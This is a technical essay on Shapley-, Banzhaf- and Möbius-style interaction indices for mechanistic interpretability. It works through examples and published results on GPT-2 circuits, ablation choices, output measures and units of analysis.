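$$I_{\text{SII}}(ij) = I_{\text{BII}}(ij) + \tfrac{1}{12}\sum_{|R|=4} I_{\text{BII}}(R) + \dots$$

$$I_{\text{STII}}(ij) = I_{\text{BII}}(ij) - \tfrac{1}{6}\sum_{|R|=3} I_{\text{BII}}(R) + \tfrac{1}{12}\sum_{|R|=4} I_{\text{BII}}(R) - \dots$$

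where every R contains i and j, and STII uses ℓ = 2. Faith-Shap has the same form as SII, with 1/20 in place of 1/12. If SII and BII differ for a pair by more than the measurement error, the pair must belong to an interaction among at least four components. If STII differs from BII, at least three are involved. The reverse does not hold, because the terms can cancel.

Comparing several indices in this way doesn't always require separate experiments. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) calculate up to ten indices from a fitted model of v, which is possible because each index is a weighted sum of Möbius coefficients. By their count, earlier methods can calculate at most four.

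### Properties that no index can combine

An index cannot be efficient at every maximum order ℓ, keep its scores fixed as ℓ changes, and also detect an AND gate. Suppose two heads produce an effect of 1 together and no effect separately. Efficiency requires their single scores to sum to 1 at ℓ = 1, and the single scores plus the pair score to sum to 1 at ℓ = 2. If the single scores stay the same, the pair must score 0, so the index misses the interaction. SII and BII keep their scores fixed but are not efficient, while STII, k-SII and Faith-Shap are efficient but their scores can change with ℓ.

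As the negative scores above show, an index that gives the best-fitting degree-2 polynomial under a symmetric weighting can assign negative scores to harmless components. So the analyst also has to choose between scores that predict v(S) as well as possible and scores whose signs describe what components do.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) proved a more general impossibility theorem in *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations*. They call an explanation efficient if it gives the exact output for the coalition it explains, which is broader than the efficiency axiom used for the indices. They call a method consistent if it returns the same explanation for every coalition. Shapley values are efficient but not consistent. For the three-way AND gate, the Shapley value of each head is 1/3, and these sum to the correct output of 1 when all three heads are intact.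 When one head is ablated, the same values predict 2/3, but the output is 0. Recalculating the Shapley values for the two remaining heads gives 0 for each.

Their "impossible trinity" is that no method can always be interpretable, consistent and efficient on every coalition. Suppose the interpretable explanations are a limited set of functions, such as polynomials of degree 2, and a network's v is not in that set. A consistent method returns one function from the set. If the method were also efficient on every coalition, that function would equal v, which contradicts the assumption that v is not in the set.

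In this form, the theorem means little more than that a short formula cannot reproduce a function that needs a longer one. Zhang and colleagues also prove a more useful, quantitative version. An analyst might divide the coalitions into groups and explain each group separately, for example with one polynomial near the intact network and another near the ablated one. The total error of these explanations plus their total distance from their average is then at least the error of the best single explanation.

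When all coalitions are weighted equally, the Faith-Banzhaf polynomial is the best single explanation. For the three-way AND gate with ℓ = 2, it is off by 1/8 on every coalition, so no set of quadratic explanations can bring the sum of error and disagreement below 0.125. Faith-Shap and STII have larger root-mean-square errors, 0.144 and 0.204, but both match the output of the intact circuit exactly.

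Zhang and colleagues tested the trade-off on classifiers of film reviews and images, using sentences and image regions as players. Their method, Harmonica, is a regression that weights coalitions equally and favours explanations with few terms. They compared methods by how far each explanation missed the true terms up to order 3, where lower is better:

| Method | Film reviews (IMDb) | Images (ImageNet) |
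|---|---|---|
| Harmonica, order 2 | 0.540 | 0.660 |
| Harmonica, order 3 | 0.174 | 0.246 |
| SHAP (estimated Shapley values) | 1.390 | 2.023 |
| STII | 7.005 | 0.474 |
| Faith-Shap | 15.528 | 0.430 |

This measure weights all coalitions equally, as Harmonica does, so it favours Harmonica over indices that use other weights. Even so, Faith-Shap and STII did better than the order-2 version of Harmonica on images. The poor results of Faith-Shap and STII on film reviews may come partly from estimating many pair scores from a limited sample, since exact Faith-Shap scores include everything a linear explanation can express. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a version of Harmonica only to coalitions near the full input. It was more accurate there but had a high error elsewhere, which is consistent with the trade-off.

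The common scale also makes it easier to interpret the recursive axiom, which derives a pair's score from the scores of single components. A cardinal-probabilistic index satisfies the axiom exactly when its distribution over p is the same for groups of every size. SII, BII, the Möbius coefficient and the external index satisfy it, but the chaining index does not, because its density is 1 for single components and 2p for pairs.

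All seven indices in the table satisfy linearity, symmetry and dummy. The maximum order is ℓ, and "size ℓ" means the property holds only for groups of that size.

| Property | Möbius | External | SII | BII | STII | Faith-Shap | Faith-Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency: scores up to order ℓ sum to the total effect | if ℓ = n | no | if ℓ = 1 | no | yes | yes | if ℓ = n |
| Generalised 2-efficiency | no | no | no | yes | no | no | yes |
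| Recursive axiom | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Interaction distribution | yes | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Monotonicity and k-monotonicity | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | size ℓ | size ℓ |
| Best-fitting polynomial of degree ℓ | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Scores do not depend on ℓ | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Swapping intact and ablated only reverses the sign of pair scores | no | no | yes | yes | no | if ℓ = 2 | if ℓ = 2 |

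## What a single interaction score cannot distinguish

A pair score of zero can mean that two components never interact, or that they interact in every context but the effects cancel. A score of 1/4 can come from a weak interaction between two components, or from a stronger one that also depends on a third component.

### Cancellation across contexts

Suppose a circuit of four components outputs 1 if an odd number of them are intact and 0 otherwise. The discrete derivative of any pair is +2 if exactly one of the other two components is intact, and −2 if both or neither are. Every pair is therefore synergistic in half its contexts and redundant in the other half, with equal strength in all of them.

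The pair's curve of average derivatives is D(p) = −2(1 − 2p)². The Banzhaf interaction index (BII) is the curve's value at p = 1/2, which is 0. The Shapley interaction index (SII) is −0.67. With a maximum order of ℓ = 2, the Shapley-Taylor index (STII) is also −0.67, and Faith-Shap gives −0.4. Noising the pair in the intact circuit gives −2.

Grabisch and Labreuche (2016) prove in *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria* that BII is a rescaled Fourier coefficient, which explains the exact zero. The Fourier transform writes v as a weighted sum of parity functions, each of which depends only on whether a group has an odd or even number of intact members. The circuit above is a constant plus one parity function of all four components, so BII is zero for every group of one to three. The note also covers Sobol' indices, which measure how much of the output's variance a group accounts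 for. For a pair in Owen's multilinear extension, the index is BII²/144. This index misses the interaction too, because positive and negative effects cancel in the averaging before the result is squared.

Some interactions score zero on every index that gives equal weight to contexts of the same size. Suppose two heads in series produce a signal, a third head adds it to the output, and a fourth subtracts it. The derivative of the first two heads is +1 if only the adding head is intact, −1 if only the subtracting head is, and 0 otherwise. The two nonzero contexts have the same size, so their contributions cancel however the index weights different sizes. The Möbius coefficients still show the interaction, with +1 for the triple that includes the adding head and −1 for the triple that includes the subtracting head.

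### The three-way XOR theorem

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* argues that a signed pair score mixes up what a component contributes uniquely, what other components could replace, and what it contributes only in combination. Its main theorem concerns a model that computes the XOR of three binary inputs, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Ablating an input means replacing it with a random bit.

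If even one input is replaced by a random bit, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so v is 1/2. If all three inputs are intact, v is 0 or 1. The game is therefore 1/2 plus or minus half a three-way AND gate, depending on the inputs. If all inputs were 1 and ablation set them to 0 instead, the game would be a three-component version of the parity circuit above, and both SII and BII would be 0 for every pair.

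According to the theorem, STII and Faith-Shap give every pair a score of 0, while SII gives ±1/4. Halving the scores of the three-way AND gate shows that the zeros depend on the maximum order:

| Index | Pair score, ℓ = 2 | Pair score, ℓ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| SII | ±1/4 | ±1/4 |
| k-SII | ±1/4 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | ±1/4 | 0 |
| STII | ±1/6 | 0 |

The proof assumes that a pair's STII depends only on the pair's own Möbius coefficient, which is true only when ℓ is above 2. At ℓ = 3, STII and Faith-Shap also give the triple its full ±1/2, so an analyst who reads the whole explanation would correctly conclude that no pair has an effect by itself and that all three inputs matter together. Only someone who computes scores up to triples and then reads only the pairs would miss the three-way interaction. The paper describes the theorem as a failure in one minimal case, not a general impossibility.

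At ℓ = 2, a pair's SII cannot show whether a third input is necessary, because a two-input AND gate worth 1/4 also gives its pair an SII of 1/4. Reporting scores for triples resolves this ambiguity.

The paper also reports results for small networks trained on the XOR task, dividing the size of its own measures by the pair scores. The ratio was 411 for SII and 320 for STII. The theorem's values imply a ratio of 2 for SII, because the proposed measure of synergy is 1/2 and the pair score is 1/4. A ratio of 411 requires a pair score of about 0.001. Averaging over inputs might explain such a small score, since half of them give +1/4 and half give −1/4. The proposed measures avoid this cancellation because they use the model's prediction error, which falls by 1/2 for every input. SII would also be +1/4 for every input if it used the error, so the large ratios give little information about the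 indices.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic contributions

The proposed replacement describes each component by three numbers. Let gᵢ(T) be the gain from restoring component i in context T, measured as the fall in prediction error or another loss. Then

$$U_i = \min_T g_i(T), \qquad R_i = g_i(\emptyset) - U_i, \qquad S_i = \max_T g_i(T) - g_i(\emptyset)$$

U is the unique part, R the redundant part and S the synergistic part. The method adapts *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (2024), but ablates parts of a fixed model instead of retraining the model on each set of features. For the XOR model, every input gets U = 0, R = 0 and S = 1/2.

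The split misses the redundancy between A and B in the three-head circuit, where either head can copy the name that C selects. Each of the three heads adds nothing in its worst context, nothing when restored alone, and 6 in its best context, so all three get U = 0, R = 0 and S = 6. R is zero for A because it compares the worst context only with the empty one, and A adds nothing in either. If the analyst instead starts from the intact circuit and measures damage, C's entire 6 moves from synergy to redundancy.

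For each component, the three parts add up to its largest gain rather than its share of the total effect. In this circuit, the parts sum to 18 across the three heads, although the total effect is 6.

The paper's version for pairs is more useful. It defines a pair's synergy as the largest positive discrete derivative in any context, and its redundancy as the size of the most negative one. By these definitions, A and B have a redundancy of 6, and A and C have a synergy of 6. D and E, inputs of the neuron that needs two of its three inputs, score 1 on both measures, which shows the cancellation behind their SII of 0.

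### Ten heads in GPT-2 small

The researchers tested both versions on ten heads of the Mary-and-John circuit: three name movers, four S-Inhibition heads, and one head each from the induction, duplicate-token and previous-token groups. Ten heads have only 1,024 coalitions, so the researchers could measure every coalition, using mean ablation and five sets of 30 prompts. They then extended the analysis to 26 heads. The table gives averages over the pairs in each group.

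| Roles of the two heads | Synergy, 10 heads | Redundancy, 10 heads | Synergy, 26 heads | Redundancy, 26 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 | 0.203 | 0.236 |
| Both S-Inhibition | 0.200 | 0.039 | 0.148 | 0.158 |
| Induction, S-Inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 | 0.475 | 0.045 |
| Duplicate-token, S-Inhibition | 0.266 | 0.000 | 0.204 | 0.146 |
| Duplicate-token, induction | 0.000 | 0.226 | 0.198 | 0.244 |
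| Induction, previous-token | 0.282 | 0.000 | 0.156 | 0.060 |

The clearest results fit the known circuit. Pairs of induction and S-Inhibition heads, which work in series, are strongly synergistic in both analyses. Duplicate-token and induction heads provide alternative routes, and their pair is purely redundant among the ten heads.

Other results are less secure. The paper describes pairs of heads that share a role as mostly redundant, but among the ten heads, both groups of such pairs show more synergy than redundancy. It also reports that synergy exceeds redundancy by 0.193 in the most synergistic pair, which is impossible if the average excess across the four pairs of induction and S-Inhibition heads is 0.380.

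Both analyses include the same four S-Inhibition heads, but their average synergy is 0.200 in the first and 0.148 in the second, larger analysis. If the first analysis left the other 16 heads intact, the second includes all of the first's contexts and many more, and adding contexts cannot lower a maximum. The larger analysis probably sampled only some of its 67 million coalitions, or used prompts that gave different values.

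The profiles of the three name movers also depend on which heads the analyst includes:

| Head | Heads in the analysis | Gain when restored alone | U | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L10H0 | 10 | −0.235 | −0.245 | 0.010 | 1.018 |
| L10H0 | 26 | −0.616 | −0.721 | 0.105 | 1.593 |
| L9H9 | 10 | −0.052 | −0.271 | 0.219 | 0.586 |
| L9H9 | 26 | −0.525 | −0.573 | 0.048 | 2.560 |
| L9H6 | 10 | 0.153 | −1.214 | 1.368 | 0.038 |
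| L9H6 | 26 | −0.299 | −1.061 | 0.763 | 0.644 |

The paper presents L10H0 and L9H9 as heads that contribute through synergy but that activation patching barely detects. Its version of patching, which restores one head while the other nine stay ablated, does barely detect them. But ordinary denoising, which also includes the effects of earlier heads in a head's score, ranks L9H9 first.

The paper attributes the negative U of L9H6, itself one of the three main name movers, to backup behaviour. A pure backup would have no effect while the main heads are working, but L9H6 lowers the margin by 1.214 in its worst context. Interference with other heads seems a better description, and it fits the earlier finding that corrupting L9H6 in an otherwise clean run raises the margin.

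### Problems with minima and maxima

A maximum does not show whether the context that produces it is typical or unique. If 26 heads work in series and produce an effect of 1, a pair's derivative is 1 in only one of about 17 million contexts. The pair's synergy is still 1, the same as for an AND gate of two heads.

Taking extremes also inflates scores when measurements are noisy. Suppose each of the 1,024 values for ten heads had an independent error with standard deviation σ. Two heads that never interact would still get an average synergy of about 5.6σ, and a redundancy of the same size, because each is the most extreme of 256 noisy derivatives. Noise was probably small in the ten-head test, since several groups have redundancies of almost exactly zero. With larger circuits, sampling can make the scores too small, because the sample may miss the most extreme context.

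The paper proves that if every coalition's value is accurate to within ε, then U is accurate to within 2ε, and R and S to within 4ε. In the worst case, getting ε down to 5% of the range of the loss for all 1,024 coalitions, with 95% confidence, takes about 2,100 samples per coalition, and R and S could still be wrong by as much as 20% of the range.

A less fragile option is to average the positive and negative derivatives separately over all contexts, with each average counting all other derivatives as zero. BII is the positive average minus the size of the negative one, so reporting both averages reveals any cancellation. Both have size 1 for a pair in the four-component parity circuit. For a pair in the 26-head chain, the positive average equals the pair's tiny BII, which correctly reflects how rare the interaction is.

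Measures based on prediction error can also fail to separate interactions from correlations. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024) gives an example from wine-quality data, where sugar and density are positively correlated but have opposing effects on quality. These effects mask each other unless a model includes both features, so each feature makes the other more useful for prediction even if their effects simply add.

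### Reporting every Möbius coefficient

The analyst can also report all the Möbius coefficients instead of a summary. They determine v exactly, but ten heads give 1,024 of them, so the list is readable only if most are close to zero.

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University argues that this is usual in trained networks. The group treats words, image regions or other inputs as players, and calls Möbius coefficients "AND interactions". In *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) reported that a small number of these interactions could approximate the outputs of various networks.

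Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, found about 20 to 80 salient interactions per input (those larger than 5% of the largest one). They acknowledged that the coefficients might be only a mathematical transformation, so they also tested whether the same interactions recurred. Between two networks trained for the same task, 50% to 95% of one network's salient interactions were also salient in the other, compared with under 5% for random sets. Training on wrongly labelled data made interactions recur less across inputs. Recurrence is better evidence than a small number of salient interactions alone, but circuits can't be compared between networks in this way, because the heads of one network have no exact counterparts in another.

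Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, proved that few interactions are salient if three conditions hold. Interactions above some size must be zero, the average output must rise as more inputs are left intact, and it must not fall too steeply as inputs are ablated. They tested three language models on 1,000 sentences, with ten words from each sentence as players. On average, 29 to 51 of the 1,024 interactions were salient, while the theorem's upper bounds averaged 184 to 293. The second condition held for 85% to 90% of the sentences. *Learning to Understand* (2024) also found that a few Möbius coefficients gave an R² close to 1 in all three of its test cases.

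Two of the exceptions that Ren and colleagues list matter for circuits. The first is random noise, which makes every coefficient nonzero. The noise variance of a coefficient doubles with each member added to the group, so the error for a group of ten is 32 times the error of a single measurement. The second is a large OR gate. If any one of 26 heads is enough to produce the behaviour, all 67 million non-empty groups of those heads have a coefficient of +1 or −1.

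### AND and OR interactions

To describe OR gates briefly, Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, introduced a second set of coefficients. For a non-empty group S,

$$I_{\text{OR}}(S) = -\sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(N \setminus L)$$

An OR interaction contributes to the output if at least one member of S is intact. A three-way OR gate has seven nonzero AND interactions but only one OR interaction.

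OR interactions are the Möbius coefficients of the damage from ablating a set of components K, v(N) − v(N \ K). They therefore equal the cross-interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured between heads in GPT-2 small. They describe a circuit starting from its intact state, whereas AND interactions describe it starting from the fully ablated state.

Li and Zhang split v into one part described by AND interactions and another described by OR interactions, choosing the split that minimises the sum of the absolute values of all the coefficients. They usually also allow small errors in v to shorten the list of interactions further. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses the same criterion.

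The criterion does not always give a unique answer. The three-head circuit has two equally short descriptions:

| Description | Coefficients |
|---|---|
| AND only | A and C: 6; B and C: 6; A, B and C: −6 |
| OR only | C: 6; A or B: 6; A, B or C: −6 |

Both descriptions reproduce every coalition, and both have a total size of 18. An equal mixture also totals 18, and no mixture has a smaller total. A search that starts from an equal split, as Li and Zhang's usually does, therefore can't reduce the total, so it stays there and returns six interactions of size 3. The AND description lists the dependence of A on C but no pair of A and B, while the OR description lists the redundancy of A and B but no pair of A and C. The data support both lists, so an analyst who publishes only one chooses which relationship readers see.

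*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applied AND and OR interactions to open language models from several families and typically found 50 to 150 per prompt. Interactions shared by two models tended to involve fewer words and to cancel each other less than those found in only one. The paper suggests that the unshared, mutually cancelling interactions behave like noise. Noise is a concern because a small error in the output can greatly change the extracted interactions, especially large ones, as *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) notes. But cancellation alone doesn't indicate noise. In the three-head circuit, +6, +6 and −6 largely cancel because the circuit has a backup.

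### Sparsity depends on the basis

A function may need only a few terms in one basis, or set of elementary functions, and many in another. Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*, point out that an AND of d inputs is a single Möbius term but needs 2ᵈ Fourier coefficients. A parity function needs few Fourier coefficients but many Möbius terms. The four-component parity circuit has two nonzero Fourier coefficients, one of them the constant, and 15 nonzero Möbius coefficients.

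Butler and colleagues found that about 200 Fourier coefficients were enough to describe the outputs of the models they tested on film reviews and captioned images. This is compatible with a short list of Möbius coefficients if the important groups are small, because each Möbius term for a group of three becomes at most eight Fourier terms. They also found that when a group had a large Fourier coefficient, its subsets usually did too, and they called this structure hierarchical. A single AND gate produces this pattern, because every subset of its inputs has a Fourier coefficient of the same size. The hierarchy may therefore come partly from the Fourier basis rather than from how the model builds up its interactions.

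The basis also determines the error from dropping small terms. Parity functions are orthogonal, so the mean squared error over all coalitions is the sum of the squares of the dropped Fourier coefficients. AND functions overlap and are all active in the intact network, so dropped coefficients with the same sign add up there. With 50 salient interactions among 1,024, the other 974 could in principle sum to almost 49 times the largest salient interaction, even if each is below 5% of it. A count of salient interactions should therefore come with the error from using only those interactions, both on average and for the intact network.

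## Choices made before the index: ablation, output measure and unit of analysis

An interaction index summarises a value function, which the analyst defines by choosing what to measure, how to ablate and what counts as one component. Suppose two components each add 2 to the logit of the right answer, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Their effects on the logit add, so they don't interact on that measure. If the logit is −4 without them, the probability is 0.02 with neither component, 0.12 with one and 0.50 with both, so their interaction in probability is +0.28. If the logit starts at 0, the probabilities are 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98, and the interaction is −0.28.

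Choosing a different index makes no difference here. Two components have only one context, so every average over contexts gives the same score.

### The output measure

The table extends the example to other measures, assuming the model chooses between two answers. Log-probability is the negative of the usual training loss, and accuracy is 1 if the logit is above 0 and 0 otherwise.

| Starting logit | Logit | Probability | Log-probability | Accuracy |
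|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | +0.28 | −0.46 | 0 |
| −3 | 0 | +0.24 | −0.74 | +1 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.24 | −0.74 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.28 | −0.46 | −1 |

Log-probability makes the pair look redundant from every starting point, because it rises more and more slowly as the logit grows. Using the loss itself as v gives the same numbers, but positive. Averaging over prompts can also hide the problem. If half the prompts start at a logit of −3 and half at −1, the average score is 0 in both probability and accuracy, although neither score is 0 on any prompt.

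Suppose components i and j change the logit by small amounts δᵢ and δⱼ, and the analyst measures f(logit) instead of the logit. The new interaction is approximately

$$\Delta_{ij}f(v) \approx f'\,\Delta_{ij}v + f''\,\delta_i\,\delta_j$$

The first term is the original interaction, rescaled. The second comes only from the curvature of f, and it can be nonzero even when the components do not interact on the original scale.

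The output measure does not always matter this much. In the three-head circuit, where A and B can each copy the name that C selects, the margin is either 0 or 6. Converting these to two other values only changes the units, so every interaction shrinks by the same factor. The choice of index matters far more in this circuit, since the score for A and B ranges from 0 to −6 depending on the index.

The name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small are a more realistic test. If we treat the average margins that Gong and colleagues measured as margins on a single prompt and consider only the two names, the probability of "Mary" is 0.929 with both groups intact, 0.908 or 0.906 with one group ablated, and 0.781 with both ablated. The interaction is −0.105, which is 71% of the total effect, compared with 55% on the margin scale. If the two groups' effects on the margin were additive, the interaction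 on the probability scale would be only −0.006. The redundancy is therefore real on both scales, and this comparison with an additive pair is an easy check for any published score.

Logit differences suit claims about what components contribute, because components add their outputs to the transformer's residual stream and the logits depend on that stream almost linearly. They also register small effects. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) note that the logit difference can reveal components with a consistent but non-pivotal role, which accuracy would miss. However, a component that raises "Mary" and "John" equally has no effect on their difference, even if the model would not produce a name without it. Probability or accuracy is better for claims about what a user would see, as long as readers know that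 some of the interaction may come from the measure's scale.

Researchers who report a percentage must also choose whether to average before or after dividing. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the Mary-and-John circuit recovered a much higher share of the model's margin when they calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged the percentages than when they divided the circuit's average margin by the model's. On a few prompts, the model's own margin was close to zero, so the share was tens of thousands of percent.

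An interaction's sign can depend on whether scores are normalised before or after averaging across prompts. Suppose a pair scores +1 on a prompt with a total effect of 4, and −0.5 on a prompt with a total effect of 0.5. Dividing the average score by the average total effect gives about +11%, but averaging the two prompts' percentages gives −37.5%.

### What replaces an ablated activation

Miller and colleagues listed six choices to make in any ablation experiment: the size of the units, whether to ablate a component's whole output or a single connection, the replacement value, the token positions, whether to destroy or restore the signal, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same combination of choices.

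Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87% of the model's margin, but other reasonable methods gave results from below 0% to above 100%. Cutting connections instead of whole heads raised the figure, while ablating at every token position lowered it. Replacing activations with those from other prompts gave lower figures than replacing them with means, and means taken over more prompts gave higher figures.

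Miller and colleagues then studied a small Tracr model, compiled from a known program, that calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection in it carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing its activation with one from another input changes nothing, so the connection does not count as part of the circuit under that ablation. It does count when its activation is set to zero, because this destroys the positional information. When the ground-truth circuit was defined using the same kind of ablation as the search, all three search methods they tested recovered it perfectly.

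In game terms, the connection is a dummy player under one ablation and essential to its coalition under the other. Both results are correct because each ablation defines a different task. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if the Mary-and-John circuit should include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, and mean ablation if it should cover only the choice of name.

Interactions change in the same way. Take the neuron from earlier sections, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its total input goes from 1 to 2. Suppose head F sends it 1 on every prompt, while D and E each send 1 on a random half of the prompts and 0 on the rest. On a prompt where all three send 1, the derivative for D and E depends on the replacement:

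| Replacement for an ablated head | F intact | F ablated | SII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Its mean (0.5 for D and E, 1 for F) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Its value on a random prompt, averaged over draws | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Under mean ablation, the total input never falls below 2, so the neuron stays fully on and none of the heads appears to matter. But neither D nor E ever sends 0.5. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that mean ablation inserts an activation that no input produces.

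Every index that averages over contexts would give the same scores in the last two rows, so the ablation alone determines those scores. In the first row, the score also depends on the index, ranging from +1 for the Möbius coefficient to −1 for the external index.

With random replacements, the researcher must also decide whether to take the values for all ablated heads from the same prompt or from separate ones. If D and E always send the same value as each other, their score is −0.5 with a shared prompt and −0.25 with separate prompts. Separate draws break the correlation between the heads and produce combinations of values that never occur when the model runs normally.

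### States that no input produces

A coalition mixes activations from two sources, and the mixture can be unnatural even when each activation is ordinary. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, proved that this can happen whenever the natural activations fill any shape other than a box aligned with the neurons. For example, if the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc, taking one neuron's value from one prompt and the other's from another can give a point outside the disc, up to 1.41 times the radius from the centre. They also measured three common intervention methods on real models. With each method, the altered activations differed from natural ones by more than natural ones differ among themselves.

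This is a greater problem for interactions than for total effects. Suppose the reference values all come from one corrupted prompt, and the game includes every component that the change of prompt affects. The intact and fully ablated states then each match what the network does on a real prompt, and efficiency refers only to these two states. All other states mix values from the two prompts. In a game with three or more components, at least three of the four states in any pair's discrete derivative are such mixtures.

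Grant and colleagues built a small network to show what can go wrong. It has four inputs and three hidden units, and it chooses class A if the hidden units' total output is positive. The third hidden unit outputs x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The researchers took a class B input, (0, 0, 1, 0), and added the average difference between the classes, which is +0.5 for x₁, +0.5 for x₂ and −0.5 for x₄. The total rose from 0 to 0.5, a normal value for class A, but all of it came from the third unit, which outputs 0 for every natural input.

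If the three changes are the players, any one or two of them leave the total at 0, and all three together raise it to 0.5. This is a three-way AND gate, with an SII of +0.25 for every pair. The calculation is exact, but the synergy belongs to a pathway that the network never uses. Moving the patched input to the nearest mixture of natural class A inputs returns the total to 0.

In an extended version, the patch also interacts with the context. A separate signal normally has to exceed 1 before the network chooses class C, but after the patch 0.75 is enough. A signal of 0.8 would therefore seem to interact with the patched inputs, but an analyst who tested only signals below 0.75 would not see this effect.

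Grant and colleagues do not conclude that all such results are wrong. A change that passes through later layers without affecting the output doesn't undermine a claim about the output, though it may matter for a claim about what happens inside those layers. They recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations from their natural range, and testing the intervention in several contexts. They also trained interventions to stay closer to natural activations, but this approach applies to methods that learn which directions to patch. They warn that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

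### Variation across prompts and settings

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) found that, even with a fixed method, the effect of cutting a single connection in GPT-2 small varied widely between prompts. The standard deviation was often about half the mean, and it often exceeded the mean when a fast gradient-based approximation was used.

They then searched for circuits in three language models on 100 resampled versions of each dataset. Two circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.561, measured as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of the two. With newly generated datasets or paraphrased prompts, the overlap was about 0.8. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses the same problem with a method that aims to guarantee the same circuit under limited changes to the dataset.

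The settings mattered too. For the date-range task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one search used mean activations, summed its scores over prompts and kept 28 connections. The reported sizes and overlaps show how other settings changed this circuit:

| Replacement | Combining prompts | Connections | Shared with the first circuit | Disagreement with the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | sum | 28 | 28 | 19% |
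| Corrupted prompt | sum | 16 | 16 | 20% |
| Corrupted prompt | median | 10 | 3 | 20% |
| Mean for each position | sum | 33 | 14 | 41% |

Méloux and colleagues emphasise the drop in overlap to 0.086 in the third row. Most of that drop came from switching from the sum to the median, because changing the replacement alone left a subset of the original circuit. The first three circuits match the model about equally well, so their match to the model gives no basis for choosing between them.

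These results concern which connections pass a cut-off. A small change in a score can therefore cause a large change in the circuit, so the results don't measure how much interaction scores vary. But they show that a pair score averaged over prompts may describe few of those prompts well, so an analyst should also report its spread across prompts.

### Splitting one component in two

The unit of analysis affects scores even when v for each physical state of the network stays the same. If a head is split into two halves, their BII scores with any other head add up to the original head's score, because BII satisfies 2-efficiency. Under SII, the total can change.

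But a split can also change the scores of heads that the analyst left alone. Suppose three heads work in series and produce an effect of 1, and the analyst divides the third into parts that are all necessary. The other two heads then have these pair scores:

| Parts of the third head | BII | SII | STII, ℓ = 2 | External |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1 |
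| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1/11 | 1/66 | 1 |

The two heads are unchanged, but their score falls because the index now treats the third head as ten components that could fail separately, and the pair matters only when all ten are intact. BII is the most sensitive of these indices to this split, even though it behaves well under a single merger. With ten parts, STII also assigns 68% of the total effect to pairs inside the split head.

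The external index avoids this in every circuit because it keeps everything outside the pair intact, however the analyst divides it. The Möbius coefficient also avoids this because it keeps everything outside the pair ablated.

### Neurons or learned features

Splitting is a practical problem for learned features. These usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Makelov and colleagues trained such dictionaries on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. Some attributes with only two values split into many features that were harder to interpret, when one or two would have been enough. The dictionaries also tended to miss an attribute when another attribute had a slightly larger effect on the activation. An attribute without a feature can't be a player, so its interactions are either attributed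 to other features or left out of the analysis.

The split works differently if each small feature covers different prompts. Suppose a feature has an interaction score of 0.5 with some head, and ten features replace it, each active on a different tenth of the prompts. With zero ablation, the nine inactive features are dummies on each prompt, and the active one scores 0.5. Averaged over all prompts, each feature scores 0.05. Both SII and BII preserve the sum, so 2-efficiency doesn't favour BII here. A fixed threshold could still discard all ten features.

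Neurons are already part of the network, so an analyst who uses them as units doesn't have to choose a dictionary size. Researchers had largely abandoned them as units because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this was mostly a mistake. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that, in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata acknowledges that the estimate depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single job.

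Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to the output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron has the same role in the output each time, but the two facts are unrelated, so its interactions should be measured separately for each.

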